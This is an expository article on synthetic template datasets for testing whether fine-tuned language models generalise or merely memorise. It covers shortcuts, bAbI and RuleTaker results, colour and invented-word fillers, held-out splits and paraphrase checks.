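# Synthetic template datasets for testing generalisation in fine-tuned language models

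## What template datasets are and what question they answer

A template dataset is a collection of short texts, typically sentences like "The cup is red", that a program generates by putting interchangeable words into fixed sentence patterns. The program also computes the right answer to a question about each text, using a rule the researcher chose. Researchers train a language model on some of the texts, test it on others, and try to infer from its answers what it has learned.

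A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the most common kind, which receives a sequence of words and predicts the next one. Training repeats this over a very large body of text, each time slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. With a template dataset, the researcher fine-tunes the model on texts, questions and answers together, until "yes" becomes the likely continuation of "The cup is red. Is the cup red?"

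A template is a sentence pattern with gaps, such as "The [object] is [colour]." Each gap is a slot, and the word or phrase that goes into it is a filler. The generator is the program that chooses templates and fillers and computes the correct answer. For the cup example, it also needs the template "Is the [object] [colour]?" and a rule for computing the answer. It puts the same object into both sentences and records "yes" if the colours match and "no" if they don't. This rule assumes that each object has only one colour, which isn't true of all real cups but can be stipulated by the researcher in a template dataset. With ten objects and eight colours, the generator can produce 10 × 8 × 8 = 640 different items, each made up of a statement, a question and an answer.

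### Two explanations of a perfect score

Suppose a researcher shuffles the 640 items, fine-tunes a model on 500 of them and tests it on the other 140, and the model answers all 140 correctly. Those 140 items were not in the training data, so the model cannot have recalled them whole. This suggests that it has learned the rule, which is to find the object's colour and compare it with the colour in the question.

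But the object doesn't affect the answer. Only the pair of colours matters, and eight colours give just 64 ordered pairs. Each pair occurs in ten items, one per object, and the chance that all ten items for a given pair land in the test part is less than one in a million. A model that had stored a list of the 64 colour pairs with their answers would therefore also score 140 out of 140. After training on "The box is red. Is the box blue?", it would give the same "no" for the cup. This is pattern memorisation, which means getting answers right by recalling trained wordings, without a rule that works for new ones. Generalisation means getting answers right on cases that differ from the training data in a stated way. The perfect score establishes generalisation only to new pairings of an object with a colour pair seen in training.

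The researcher needs items on which the rule and the list give different answers. Testing on more items of the same sort would not help, because their answers match on all of them. Another way to get the answers is to look for the question's colour word anywhere in the statement. This word search gives the same answers as the rule on all 640 items.

| Test item | Compare with the object's colour | Recall the colour pair | Search for the colour word |
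|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is red. Is the cup red? | yes | yes | yes |
| The cup is red. Is the cup blue? | no | no | no |
| The cup is violet. Is the cup violet? ("violet" never occurred in training) | yes | nothing stored | yes |
| The cup is red and the box is blue. Is the cup blue? | no | nothing stored | yes |

The violet cup example distinguishes the rule from the list, but distinguishing the rule from the word search requires the sentence with two objects. The researcher needs more than one such sentence, because a model with nothing stored may still guess correctly. A real network may also do something that fits none of the columns, or a mixture of them. The table only shows which answers would count against which explanation.

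Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Let *f*\* be the intended rule, and let |*f*| be the length in bits of the shortest description of a rule *f*. Suppose another rule *r* gives the same answers as *f*\* on every training input and is shorter (|*r*| < |*f*\*|). A learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will then prefer *r* to *f*\*, and nothing in the training data can correct this.

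Their smallest example uses strings of 0s and 1s. The intended rule accepts a string if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify among strings of up to four digits, so a learner can fit the data perfectly by listing those two, but it will then wrongly reject 000111. With so little training data, the list can be shorter to describe than the rule. Similarly, a learner can fit a template dataset with very few colours using a short list of colour pairs.

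A standard theorem, which Yang and colleagues restate, explains why ordinary testing misses this. If a learner chooses the shortest rule *r* that fits *n* randomly drawn training items, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on further items from the same source is at most

(|*r*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

For a rule of 20 bits, 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.7%. It holds whether or not *r* is the rule the researcher had in mind, and it is tighter for a shorter *r*. The theorem doesn't cover items from any other source.

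The theory is an idealisation, since neural networks may not learn the shortest rule, but the same paper reports an experiment with the predicted outcome. Small Transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. A model given the whole record of intermediate steps was nearly perfect on records up to the training limit of 595 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. A model of the same design that was given only the current subproblem stayed accurate over most of the longer range.

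### Kinds of test and kinds of failure

An in-distribution test uses new items made with the same generator and settings as the training data, such as the 140 leftover items. An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ from the training data in a known respect, such as a new colour or a second object. A model that handles violet cups may still fail when a box appears beside the cup, so out-of-distribution accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what changed.

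*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses these tests to classify the ways a model can fail. A model overfits when it succeeds on the training data but fails an in-distribution test. For example, a model that had memorised the 500 training items word for word and guessed at everything else would fail on the 140 leftover items. A model that relied on the list of colour pairs would pass that test.

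A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer correct. In the running example, the shortcut is the presence of the question's colour word anywhere in the statement. Geirhos and colleagues gave a similarly simple example with pictures, training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, because the moons were smaller. In-distribution tests, however large, could not have shown whether the network was using shape, position or pixel count.

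To identify shortcuts, Yang and colleagues ask whether two rules give the same answers in training but different answers elsewhere. This suits template data better than the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. That definition fits noisy real-world data. In a template dataset, however, the generator computes the answer from the core feature, so no other feature can add information and nothing would count as a shortcut. Yet a model can still rely on the word search, which predicts the answer exactly as well as the rule does.

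Machine learning researchers usually split one dataset at random, often into 80% for training and 20% for testing. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, points out that this cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut is equally present in both parts. In that study, the shortcut was text length. With ordinary text, a researcher has to suspect a shortcut before looking for it, and then find other texts that lack it.

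### Why researchers invent the data

Researchers generate their own sentences about cups, even though natural ones are plentiful, partly because the program that generates each sentence can also label it. Nobody has to read and label 640 items by hand, and the labels are right as long as the program is correct.

A generator also lets the researcher change one thing at a time. *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (Kuhnle, 2020) argues for this at length and describes ShapeWorld, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes with statements about them. A researcher can set it to leave red squares out of the training data but keep other red shapes and squares of other colours. The model can still learn "red" and "square", and testing it on red squares then shows whether it can combine them. With photographs or newspaper text, the researcher would have to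 find and remove every example of a red square, which might remove other things too.

Text the model read before the experiment can also affect its test scores. When fine-tuning data overlap with the test, scores rise without any real improvement, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the usual training measurements look the same whether or not the improvement is real. Overlap with the original training text is even harder to check. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches training text for reworded copies of test items, and says its estimate of their number is probably too low, in part because developers now deliberately produce rephrased text in bulk.

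Inventing sentences reduces this overlap but does not eliminate it. Any current language model can say whether a red cup is red before anyone fine-tunes it, so a perfect score afterwards might not be due to the fine-tuning at all. Researchers therefore have to measure the score beforehand as well, or use material that the model cannot have seen. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn about categories, did the latter. Its results on existing models were hard to interpret because their training text was so mixed, so the researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple stories with added sentences about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast.

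*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language instead of English, with 250 words in five classes of 50. The language's grammar lets any word of class M precede any word of class N, and likewise for P and Q. Each of these pairs occurred only once before the researchers split the data into training and test sets, so no test pair appeared in training. If a model predicts the right class for the second word of a test pair, it cannot be recalling that pair.

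Kuhnle warns that the more artificial the set-up, the greater the risk that a better score means nothing outside it, usually because the researcher defined the ability too loosely and the test measured a simpler one. For example, a researcher who generated only the 640 items to test "understanding of colour statements" would have tested, at most, the word search, in which the model only has to match two words.

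### Origins: the bAbI tasks

The best-known ancestor of today's template datasets is bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built at Facebook and described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). Its generator simulates a small world in which people move around and pick things up. A command such as "joe go playground" changes the state of the world, and a simple grammar turns the command into an English sentence. The program then works out the answer to each question from the state of the world. To vary the wording, the generator may write "get" as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The whole vocabulary is about 150 words.

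Weston and colleagues designed each task to isolate one skill. One consists of yes/no questions ("Is John in the playground?"), another adds simple negation, and in another the system must infer the colour of Greg, a swan, from the fact that Lily is a swan and is white. They used 1,000 questions per task for training and 1,000 for testing, and counted 95% as a pass, a threshold they called arbitrary. Their best system passed 16 of the 20 tasks, but its training data also marked which sentences supported each answer. They also said that the tasks were no substitute for real data.

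Later systems solved nearly all of bAbI, but researchers then questioned the scores. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that on the task about object sizes, a model scored 91% without useful access to the stories and 93% with it. The original tests were also all in-distribution. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, rebuilt the generator so that the test could combine skills that the training data kept separate. On twelve of the tasks, the language model T5 scored 99.5% on the original test and 67.4% on the new combinations. More than tripling the training data with extra questions raised the score on the new combinations only to 72.2%, while a much smaller but more varied training set of about 25,000 examples raised it to 84.8%. Even then, T5 did fairly well on questions like "Where is John?" but very badly on yes/no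 questions, though the two forms often require the same knowledge.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, since T5 is tiny by present standards. Other researchers had meanwhile moved from rules that a model must work out from examples to rules written in the text. In the RuleTaker data from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), for example, "Alan is blue" may appear beside "All rough people are green". *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still uses bAbI, but notes that the dataset's small vocabulary may limit generalisation.

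A newer version, BABILong, scatters the same facts through long passages from books. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), even the leading models had not mastered its three-fact task. This task is harder than the original but isolates reasoning less well, since a model may fail just by missing three short sentences among many pages of irrelevant prose.

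## How the sentences are generated, filled and split

A generator can compute the answer for a sentence like "The cup is red" by comparing two words, but it needs a more general method when the answer depends on several sentences. For the RuleTaker data, Clark and colleagues used a program that wrote everything in a logical notation, worked out the answers in that notation, and then translated the result into English.

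### From logic to English

Each RuleTaker item consists of a context (some facts and some rules), a statement, and the answer "true" or "false". The generator creates the context first. Half of the items are about people, and each fact in these items gives a person one attribute, such as is(Bob, big) for "Bob is big". The names come from a pool of 10, although the paper's appendix lists only eight. The 14 possible attributes include four colours (red, blue, green and white) and words such as "kind", "rough" and "young". The other half are about animals and also contain relations, as in "The cat chases the dog."

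Each context uses only a handful of the names and attributes. If the generator drew from the full pools every time, a rule about rough people would seldom find a rough person to apply to, and little would follow. The program draws up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random. A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, for example

is(X, young) and is(X, round) → is(X, kind),

where X can be anyone.

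Next, the program applies the rules to the facts repeatedly until nothing new follows. In one published example, Alan is blue, rough and young; Bob is big and round; Charlie is big, blue and green; and Dave is green and rough. The four rules are that big people are rough, young and round people are kind, round and big people are blue, and rough people are green. The first pass adds four facts. Bob and Charlie are rough because they are big, Bob is blue because he is round and big, and Alan is green because he is rough. The second pass adds only that Bob is green, because he is rough, and a third pass adds nothing. The depth of a fact is the number of steps in its shortest proof, so "Bob is big" has depth 0, "Bob is rough" has depth 1 and "Bob is green" has depth 2.

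Any statement the program cannot derive counts as false, a convention logicians call the closed-world assumption. Nobody in the example is both young and round, so "Bob is kind" is false. RuleTaker allows Charlie to be both blue and green, so "Dave is blue" is likewise false only because nothing supports it, not because Dave is green. The generator for the cup sentences, by contrast, does not allow a red cup to also be blue.

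The program discards any context that contradicts itself or whose longest proof is too short for the dataset it is building. For each remaining context, it picks up to four questions at each depth, half true and half false. It uses "not" to turn some true statements into false ones and some false statements into true ones. A dataset with proofs of up to *d* steps therefore has up to 4(*d* + 1) questions per context.

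English comes last. For each rule, the program chooses at random among three templates:

- If [condition] and [condition] then [conclusion].
- All [attribute] people are [attribute].
- [Attribute] people are [attribute].

The rule is(X, rough) → is(X, green) can become "If someone is rough then they are green", "All rough people are green" or "Rough people are green". The last two patterns work only for rules that are purely about attributes. Because the program works out the answer before it chooses any wording, a researcher can replace the templates and keep the answers. Clark and colleagues did this in a further set, for which crowd workers rewrote the sentences in their own words.

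They generated five datasets of 100,000 items each, with proofs of at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps. They used 70% of each for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, and kept all questions about one context in the same part. A context in the deepest dataset can have 24 questions, so if they had shuffled the questions individually, nearly every test context would also have appeared in training.

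### Accuracy by depth of reasoning

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a Transformer from 2019, on each dataset separately. All five models scored above 99% on in-distribution tests, but their scores differed widely on the deepest dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four models that had not seen the deepest proofs in training.

| Depth of the question | Trained on depth 0 | Trained up to depth 1 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 |
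|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

The model trained on proofs of up to two steps scored 99.5% in distribution but only 71.1% on proofs of three steps. The model trained on proofs of up to three steps scored 99.3% in distribution and still reached 97.6% on proofs of five steps. It is unclear why training on proofs one step longer made such a difference, and the in-distribution scores were too close to predict it.

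Many of the low figures are well below the 50% that guessing would give. Most of the deep questions are about facts that the rules do prove, but the depth-0 model had learned to call everything false unless the context stated it outright. This strategy always worked on its training data, where no question needed a rule. The model scored 10.2% at depth 4 because it consistently applied the same strategy there, much as a model relying on the word search would answer "yes" when the box is blue and the question is about the cup.

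Clark and colleagues said that RoBERTa reproduced the answers of a formal reasoner, but they left open whether it was reasoning. Later researchers disputed how far that result extended, and two of Clark and colleagues' own tests had already given reason for caution.

In one experiment, the researchers took 5,904 questions whose correct answer was "true", removed each sentence of the context in turn (about 19 per context), and asked the question again. Removing a sentence essential to the proof should change the answer to "false". The model made this change in 81% of cases, whereas a theorem prover always would. When the removed sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer more than 99% of the time.

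Overall accuracy in this test was 96.3%, but that overstates the model's performance because irrelevant deletions outnumbered essential ones by 93,232 to 20,746. A model that ignored the deletions and always answered "true" would have scored 82%. The 81% accuracy on essential deletions is more informative, because it means that in nearly one in five of those cases the model still called a statement true when the context no longer supported it. Its answer in those cases can't have depended on the proof as a reasoner's would.

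The other test used a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly and four sets of rules about electrical circuits, all written by hand. Apart from "is", none of their nouns, attributes or relations had occurred in the fine-tuning data. Every model trained on at least one step of reasoning scored 97.5% or more on the bird puzzle, though the puzzle has only 40 questions in each of two versions. On Electricity4, the largest circuit set, models trained on deeper reasoning scored lower, the reverse of the usual order. The depth-1 model scored 97.5%, the depth-2 model 93.6%, the depth-3 model 86.0%, and the model trained on the deepest data only 76.7%.

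Clark and colleagues traced nearly all of these errors to questions where a rule's conditions aren't met and its conclusion is about something different from its conditions. For example, a rule might be that the bell rings if a current runs through the circuit and the circuit has a bell. When those conditions aren't met, "The bell is ringing" is false, but the models trained on deeper proofs tended to get such questions wrong. The generator had very rarely produced questions like these, so an in-distribution test would hardly have revealed the weakness.

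The depth-1 model's 97.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because the depth-0 model scored 91.9% on the same questions. It could only look up stated facts, but it could answer most of the questions correctly by calling everything else false.

### Colours and what models expect of them

The choice of words can affect accuracy even when the logic does not depend on it. Clark and colleagues consistently replaced each word in the depth-3 data with a random other word, so that the rules still held but the sentences were no longer grammatical. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 83.3%, compared with 99.3% on the original sentences. Pretraining on English evidently made the task easier.

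Colours are popular fillers because they are easy to swap. English has eleven basic colour terms, and all of them fit into "The cup is [colour]" without changing anything else. However, no colour in the list can be a shade of another. If the list contains both "red" and "scarlet", a generator that compares only the words will record "no" as the answer to "The cup is scarlet. Is the cup red?", and a model that sensibly answers "yes" will be marked wrong.

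A more serious problem is that a pretrained model already associates certain objects with certain colours. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of the eleven colours. It sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots and spinach), 208 with a few (such as apples), and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as shirts and cars).

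Text is a poor guide to these colours because people seldom mention what everyone knows. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". The language models that Paik and colleagues tested were small for their time. The best of them named the most typical colour for only 43% of the single-colour objects, compared with 44% for counting word pairs in the books.

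Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models from the GPT-3 family five worked examples and then asked about the same objects. Accuracy on single-colour objects rose from 19.7% for the smallest model to 82.3% for the largest. The largest model in Google's PaLM family reached 80.8%. In both families, the biggest models also agreed more closely with the human ratings than with the word counts. These models are long out of date, but because the associations became more accurate with size, today's models are very unlikely to have weaker ones.

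Some items in a template dataset can be answered without the statement. A model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow can answer "The banana is yellow. Is the banana yellow?" from the question alone, but the same association gives the wrong answer if the statement is "The banana is blue". If the generator combines every object with all of eight colours, the banana is yellow in only one statement out of eight, so a model that relies on such associations will usually score lower. If the generator produces only realistic combinations, the same model will appear to use the statements even when it doesn't. Using objects with no typical colour, such as shirts and cars, instead of bananas and carrots avoids most of the problem in both cases.

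### Invented words

Invented words go further, since nobody has expectations about the colour of a "dax". But people still pick up hints of meaning from the letter patterns in a made-up word. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested whether large language models do the same in two experiments with made-up Italian words, and found little sign of it. A comparison between people and models may therefore be unequal even when the words are new to both.

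Invented words have a drawback for models because of tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. A common word like "red" is usually a single token, but an invented word typically breaks into several fragments, each of which also occurs in other words the model was trained on. The researcher can avoid this by adding the invented word to the model's vocabulary as a new token. However, the numbers that represent the new token inside the network then start out untrained, so the model can learn the word only from the fine-tuning data. If the model fails a test, it may have learned the rule but not the word. The researcher can check for this by first testing the word in the kind of sentence where it occurred in training.

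Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, combined invented words with colours in a task that researchers still use. Participants saw short instructions in a made-up language and answered with rows of coloured circles. Four of the seven words named colours. In one version "dax" was red, "wif" was green and "lug" was blue. The other three words acted on their neighbours:

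| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → red, red, red |
| blicket | puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green, red, green |
| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → blue, red |

The words can also combine. To follow "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first works out "wif blicket dax" (green, red, green) and then moves the blue of "lug" to the front, which gives blue, green, red, green.

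Participants studied 14 examples. The fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself in these examples, but every test instruction combined it with other words. Lake and colleagues reshuffled the words and colours for each participant, so that no chance match between a sound and a colour could help everyone. They also offered two colours that no word stood for, which made it harder to find an answer by elimination.

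People who passed the attention checks and the study phase gave the whole row correctly 84.3% of the time when the instruction used one of the three special words, and 76.0% when it used several. Recurrent neural networks, an older design than the Transformer, never scored above 2.5% on the test instructions after training on the same 14 examples.

Akyürek and Andreas (2021) explained part of the failure in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*. In the 14 study examples, the colour for "zup" only occurs in a row of length one. This created an unintended shortcut, because it was unclear from the examples whether the colour belonged to the word or to short answers. When "zup" appeared in a longer instruction, the networks produced colours that they had seen in longer rows. Akyürek and Andreas improved accuracy by adding a component that stores a direct translation for each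 word, separately from the machinery that arranges the output.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard Transformer but changed how they trained it. They used a long series of small tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. Every input contained both the study examples and a new instruction, so the network could learn how to use examples in general, and its weights stayed fixed at test time. It answered correctly 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% for people. When the researchers took only its most probable answer each time, it made no mistakes.

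That perfect score covered ten test instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a closely related network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic in the same study. They kept the study examples but generated 100 different test instructions. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

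They also found that accuracy on one instruction depended on which colour had occurred only by itself in the study examples. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. Shuffling the study examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%, but the difference was still far too large to be statistical noise. The network's whole vocabulary consisted of invented words and colours, so it can't have learned a bias about yellow from other text. Making fillers interchangeable in the generator evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will perform equally well with each of them, and an average over all colours would have hidden the difference.

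For comparison, GPT-4 scored 58% on the colour task in Lake and Baroni's supplementary experiments. That result dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Random splits

After choosing the fillers, the researcher has to decide which sentences to keep for the test. Leaving the questions aside for now, 8 objects, 8 colours and 5 templates give 8 × 8 × 5 = 320 sentences. A random 80/20 split puts 256 of them into training and 64 into the test. Each object–colour pair occurs in five sentences, one per template. If "The cup is red" is in the test, the pair is new to the model only if the other four sentences about a red cup are there too. The chance of this is about 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so about 99.8% of test sentences have a pair that the model has already seen in training. Fewer than one random split in fifty would have a new pair in the test.

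More generally, with *T* templates and a fraction *q* of the sentences in the test, the expected share of test sentences with a familiar pair is roughly

1 − *q*^(*T* − 1).

With two templates and the same 80/20 split, 80% of test sentences contain a pair that also appears in training. With one template, none do, because each pair occurs in only one sentence. Adding templates therefore makes a random test easier for a model that has only memorised the pairs, even though the dataset looks more varied.

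### Holding out pairs or words

To test new combinations, the researcher has to choose them deliberately. If the objects and colours are each numbered from 1 to 8, holding out the pairs with matching numbers (object 1 with colour 1, object 2 with colour 2, and so on) removes eight pairs, or 40 sentences, from training. Every object still occurs in training with seven colours, and every colour with seven objects, so each word remains familiar and none becomes rarer than the others.

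Holding out a whole colour, such as violet, also removes eight pairs and 40 sentences, but it tests a different kind of generalisation.

| Split | Training sentences | Test sentences | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 | 256 | 64 | almost always just the exact sentence |
| Eight diagonal pairs | 280 | 40 | the combination of object and colour |
| One whole colour | 280 | 40 | the colour word itself |

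The held-out colour is absent from the fine-tuning data, but "violet" appears many times in the model's pretraining data. The word would be meaningless to a network trained from scratch, so failure would be unsurprising. Researchers often compromise by including the word in training, but only in one simple use, as with "zup".

SCAN, a dataset in which a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has a split of this kind. In its training set, "jump" occurs only by itself. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared several models on this split and a random one. A Transformer trained from scratch scored 100% on the random split and 0.1% on the "jump" split. The pretrained model T5 scored about 95% on both. BART, also pretrained on English, fell from 99.1% to 0.4%, so knowing the word from pretraining was not enough to succeed.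 Sun and colleagues also found that the models seldom ranked in the same order on different datasets meant to test this kind of generalisation, and that the choice of words could strongly affect the conclusions.

A model may score near zero on such a split partly because the training data contain so little information about the held-out word. *COGS* (2020), which tests models on translating English sentences into logical formulas, originally included one training example for each special word. With 100 examples per word, all three models tested were significantly better at using those words in new grammatical roles. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) likewise concluded that earlier tests had underestimated standard networks.

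When a dataset contains questions, the researcher must remove a held-out pair, such as "cup" and "red", from the questions as well as the statements. With eight colours for the statement and eight for the question, each object has 64 combinations. Removing every statement that the cup is red eliminates eight of these, but seven others still ask "Is the cup red?" after a statement that it is some other colour. The answer to all seven is "no", so a model could learn to always answer this question with "no" and then fail the test for a reason unrelated to combining words. Removing the pair from the questions too brings the total removed to 15 combinations.

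Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) built CLEVR-HOPE, a dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures of blocks, for *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*. They chose 29 pairs of attributes, such as "rubber cylinder" and "brown sphere". For each pair, they made a separate training set of 560,000 pictures with questions, and removed the pair from both the pictures and the text. A similar earlier dataset had restricted only the pictures, so the supposedly new combinations could still appear in the training questions.

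Each held-out pair came with four test sets. Two used crowded scenes and complicated questions, one with the held-out pair and one without it. The other two, again with and without the pair, showed a single block and asked whether it matched a description. If a model did well with one block but badly in the crowded scenes, its difficulty was with the reasoning rather than the combination of attributes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledged that the models they used were modest even by the standards of 2023.

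In the crowded scenes, accuracy settled 5 to 6 points lower on held-out pairs than on familiar ones. More training data of the same kind did not close the gap, but more variety did. The gap was 7 to 14 points for pairs of material and shape, which allow only six combinations (two materials and three shapes), and usually close to zero for types of pair with 16 or more combinations.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a further experiment with only colours and shapes, because the types with many combinations had all involved colour, and colours might have been easier to learn. They varied the number of combinations in training from 4 to 24 and again found a larger gap when there were fewer combinations.

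Later work on image models is consistent with this. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes small networks trained on artificial scenes that together contained between 10% and 90% of all possible objects. With few objects in training, the networks recognised unseen ones hardly better than a method that ignores which attributes belong together. As coverage increased, accuracy rose steeply to nearly perfect. The diagonal split leaves 87.5% of the object–colour pairs in training, so it is a mild test by this standard. Holding out several diagonals would make it harder while keeping every word equally frequent.

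Test combinations can also differ in how new they are. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues took models that match pictures with captions and tested them on combinations that were fully seen, partly unseen or fully unseen. Accuracy fell at each step, so the average score on a test that mixes all three depends on the proportion of each.

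### What a held-out pair leaves open

Success on the diagonal split rules out one form of pattern memorisation, in which the model stores a list of objects with their colours. The model could still have memorised the list of 64 colour pairs described earlier, which ignores the objects and so works for a red cup too. Ruling this out requires holding out either some pairs of statement colour and question colour, or a whole colour.

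A model may also get a new item right because the most similar training items have the same answer. A red cup, for example, resembles a red box and a blue cup. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task where relying on similarity must fail. It uses a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray never gave the model the correct result for one of the eight possible groups of three cells. Changing any single digit in a group reverses the result, so the three groups most similar to the missing one all have the opposite result.

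The model could still work out the missing result indirectly, because a mistake there led to mistakes in later steps that it did receive feedback on. Small Transformers sometimes did this, succeeding in 8 of 80 runs with short training and in 47 of 60 when Gray trained for longer on the cases that had failed at first. In a second task with 49 pairs of operations, arranged as a 7 × 7 grid, Gray trained on 48 and tested on the missing one. The Transformer beat the similarity-based methods on all four pairs that Gray analysed in detail. These experiments show that a Transformer can learn a rule for a case whose answer it has never seen, but passing an ordinary held-out-pair test doesn't show that a model has done so, since similarity would often be enough to pass.

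The choice of held-out pair can also affect the result. In CLEVR-HOPE, accuracy varied by about 25 points from one pair to another, and the scores for yellow and green differed widely in the colour task. The diagonal split makes this easy to check, because shifting every colour along by one place gives a new diagonal. After seven shifts, each of the 64 pairs has been in the test set exactly once. This requires fine-tuning the model eight times, but gives a score for every object and every colour.

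## Paraphrases and held-out templates

Holding out a pair or a colour tests the model on new content in familiar wording. In the diagonal split, the model trains on all five templates, so a test item may pair a familiar template with a red cup, which is new to the model. To find out how much a model depends on familiar wording, the researcher has to reword items while keeping their content the same.

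### Ways to reword a sentence

The smallest change swaps one word for a synonym and keeps the pattern, which tests whether the model connects the two words. Verbs are easier to vary this way than colours, which have few exact synonyms ("crimson" is only one kind of red). The bAbI generator, for example, used "grabbed" and "picked up". A larger change keeps the content words but rearranges the sentence, which tests whether the model can find the object and the colour in unfamiliar positions. In free rewriting, a person or another language model restates the item with no limits on wording or structure. This comes closest to ordinary text, but it changes many things at once, so the researcher can't tell which one caused an error.

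| Version of "The cup is red" | Change | What might still work without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is red. | one synonym | recalling the sentence pattern |
| Red is the colour of the cup. | new structure | searching for the word "red" |
| Someone painted the cup to match a ripe tomato. | free rewriting | neither of these |

The last version is the most demanding, but a model could also fail it through not knowing about tomatoes.

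Researchers can measure how far a paraphrase departs from the original. In *VWEN*, a study of Vietnamese paraphrasing, Nguyen (2026) combined the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into the other's with the number needed to turn one string of syllables into the other. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of content words in common. On average, its 126 reworded questions shared about a third of their content words with the originals.

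An average success rate across paraphrases can hide which words success depends on. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote four facts into a model by editing a small part of its parameters, using one phrasing per fact, and then tested five other phrasings of each. Half of the 20 attempts succeeded, ranging from four out of five for one fact to one out of five for another. Success depended on whether the new phrasing ended in the same words as the trained one. A test that reworded only the beginnings of sentences would therefore have made the facts appear to generalise well.

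### Checking that the meaning survives

The generator computes the answer before anyone rewords the question, so a paraphrase that changes the meaning can leave a wrong answer in the data. Simple automatic checks don't catch this. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used one language model to reword school science questions and another to answer them, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. The program accepted any rewording that differed from the original and was long enough. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that the model had occasionally added or dropped information, so these changes may account for part of the fall. But the program reverted to the original question after repeated failures, which would make the fall look smaller.

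A stronger check uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If each sentence follows from the other, they should mean the same thing. Nguyen filtered training pairs this way and found the filter to be the most effective stage of the procedure. A common similarity score would have been useless at a strict setting, because it is higher for sentences that share words and would have rejected every pair with a large change in wording.

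But the two-way check often accepts an answer to a question as a paraphrase of it, which matters for template datasets because they contain many questions. Some of Nguyen's comparison models, fine-tuned on a corpus with almost no questions, answered 16 to 26% of the questions they were supposed to reword, and between 60 and 68% of these answers passed the check. For example, one model turned a question about what restrictions a monarch faces into a statement that monarchs have restricted power. Nguyen suggests also checking that a reworded question is still a question.

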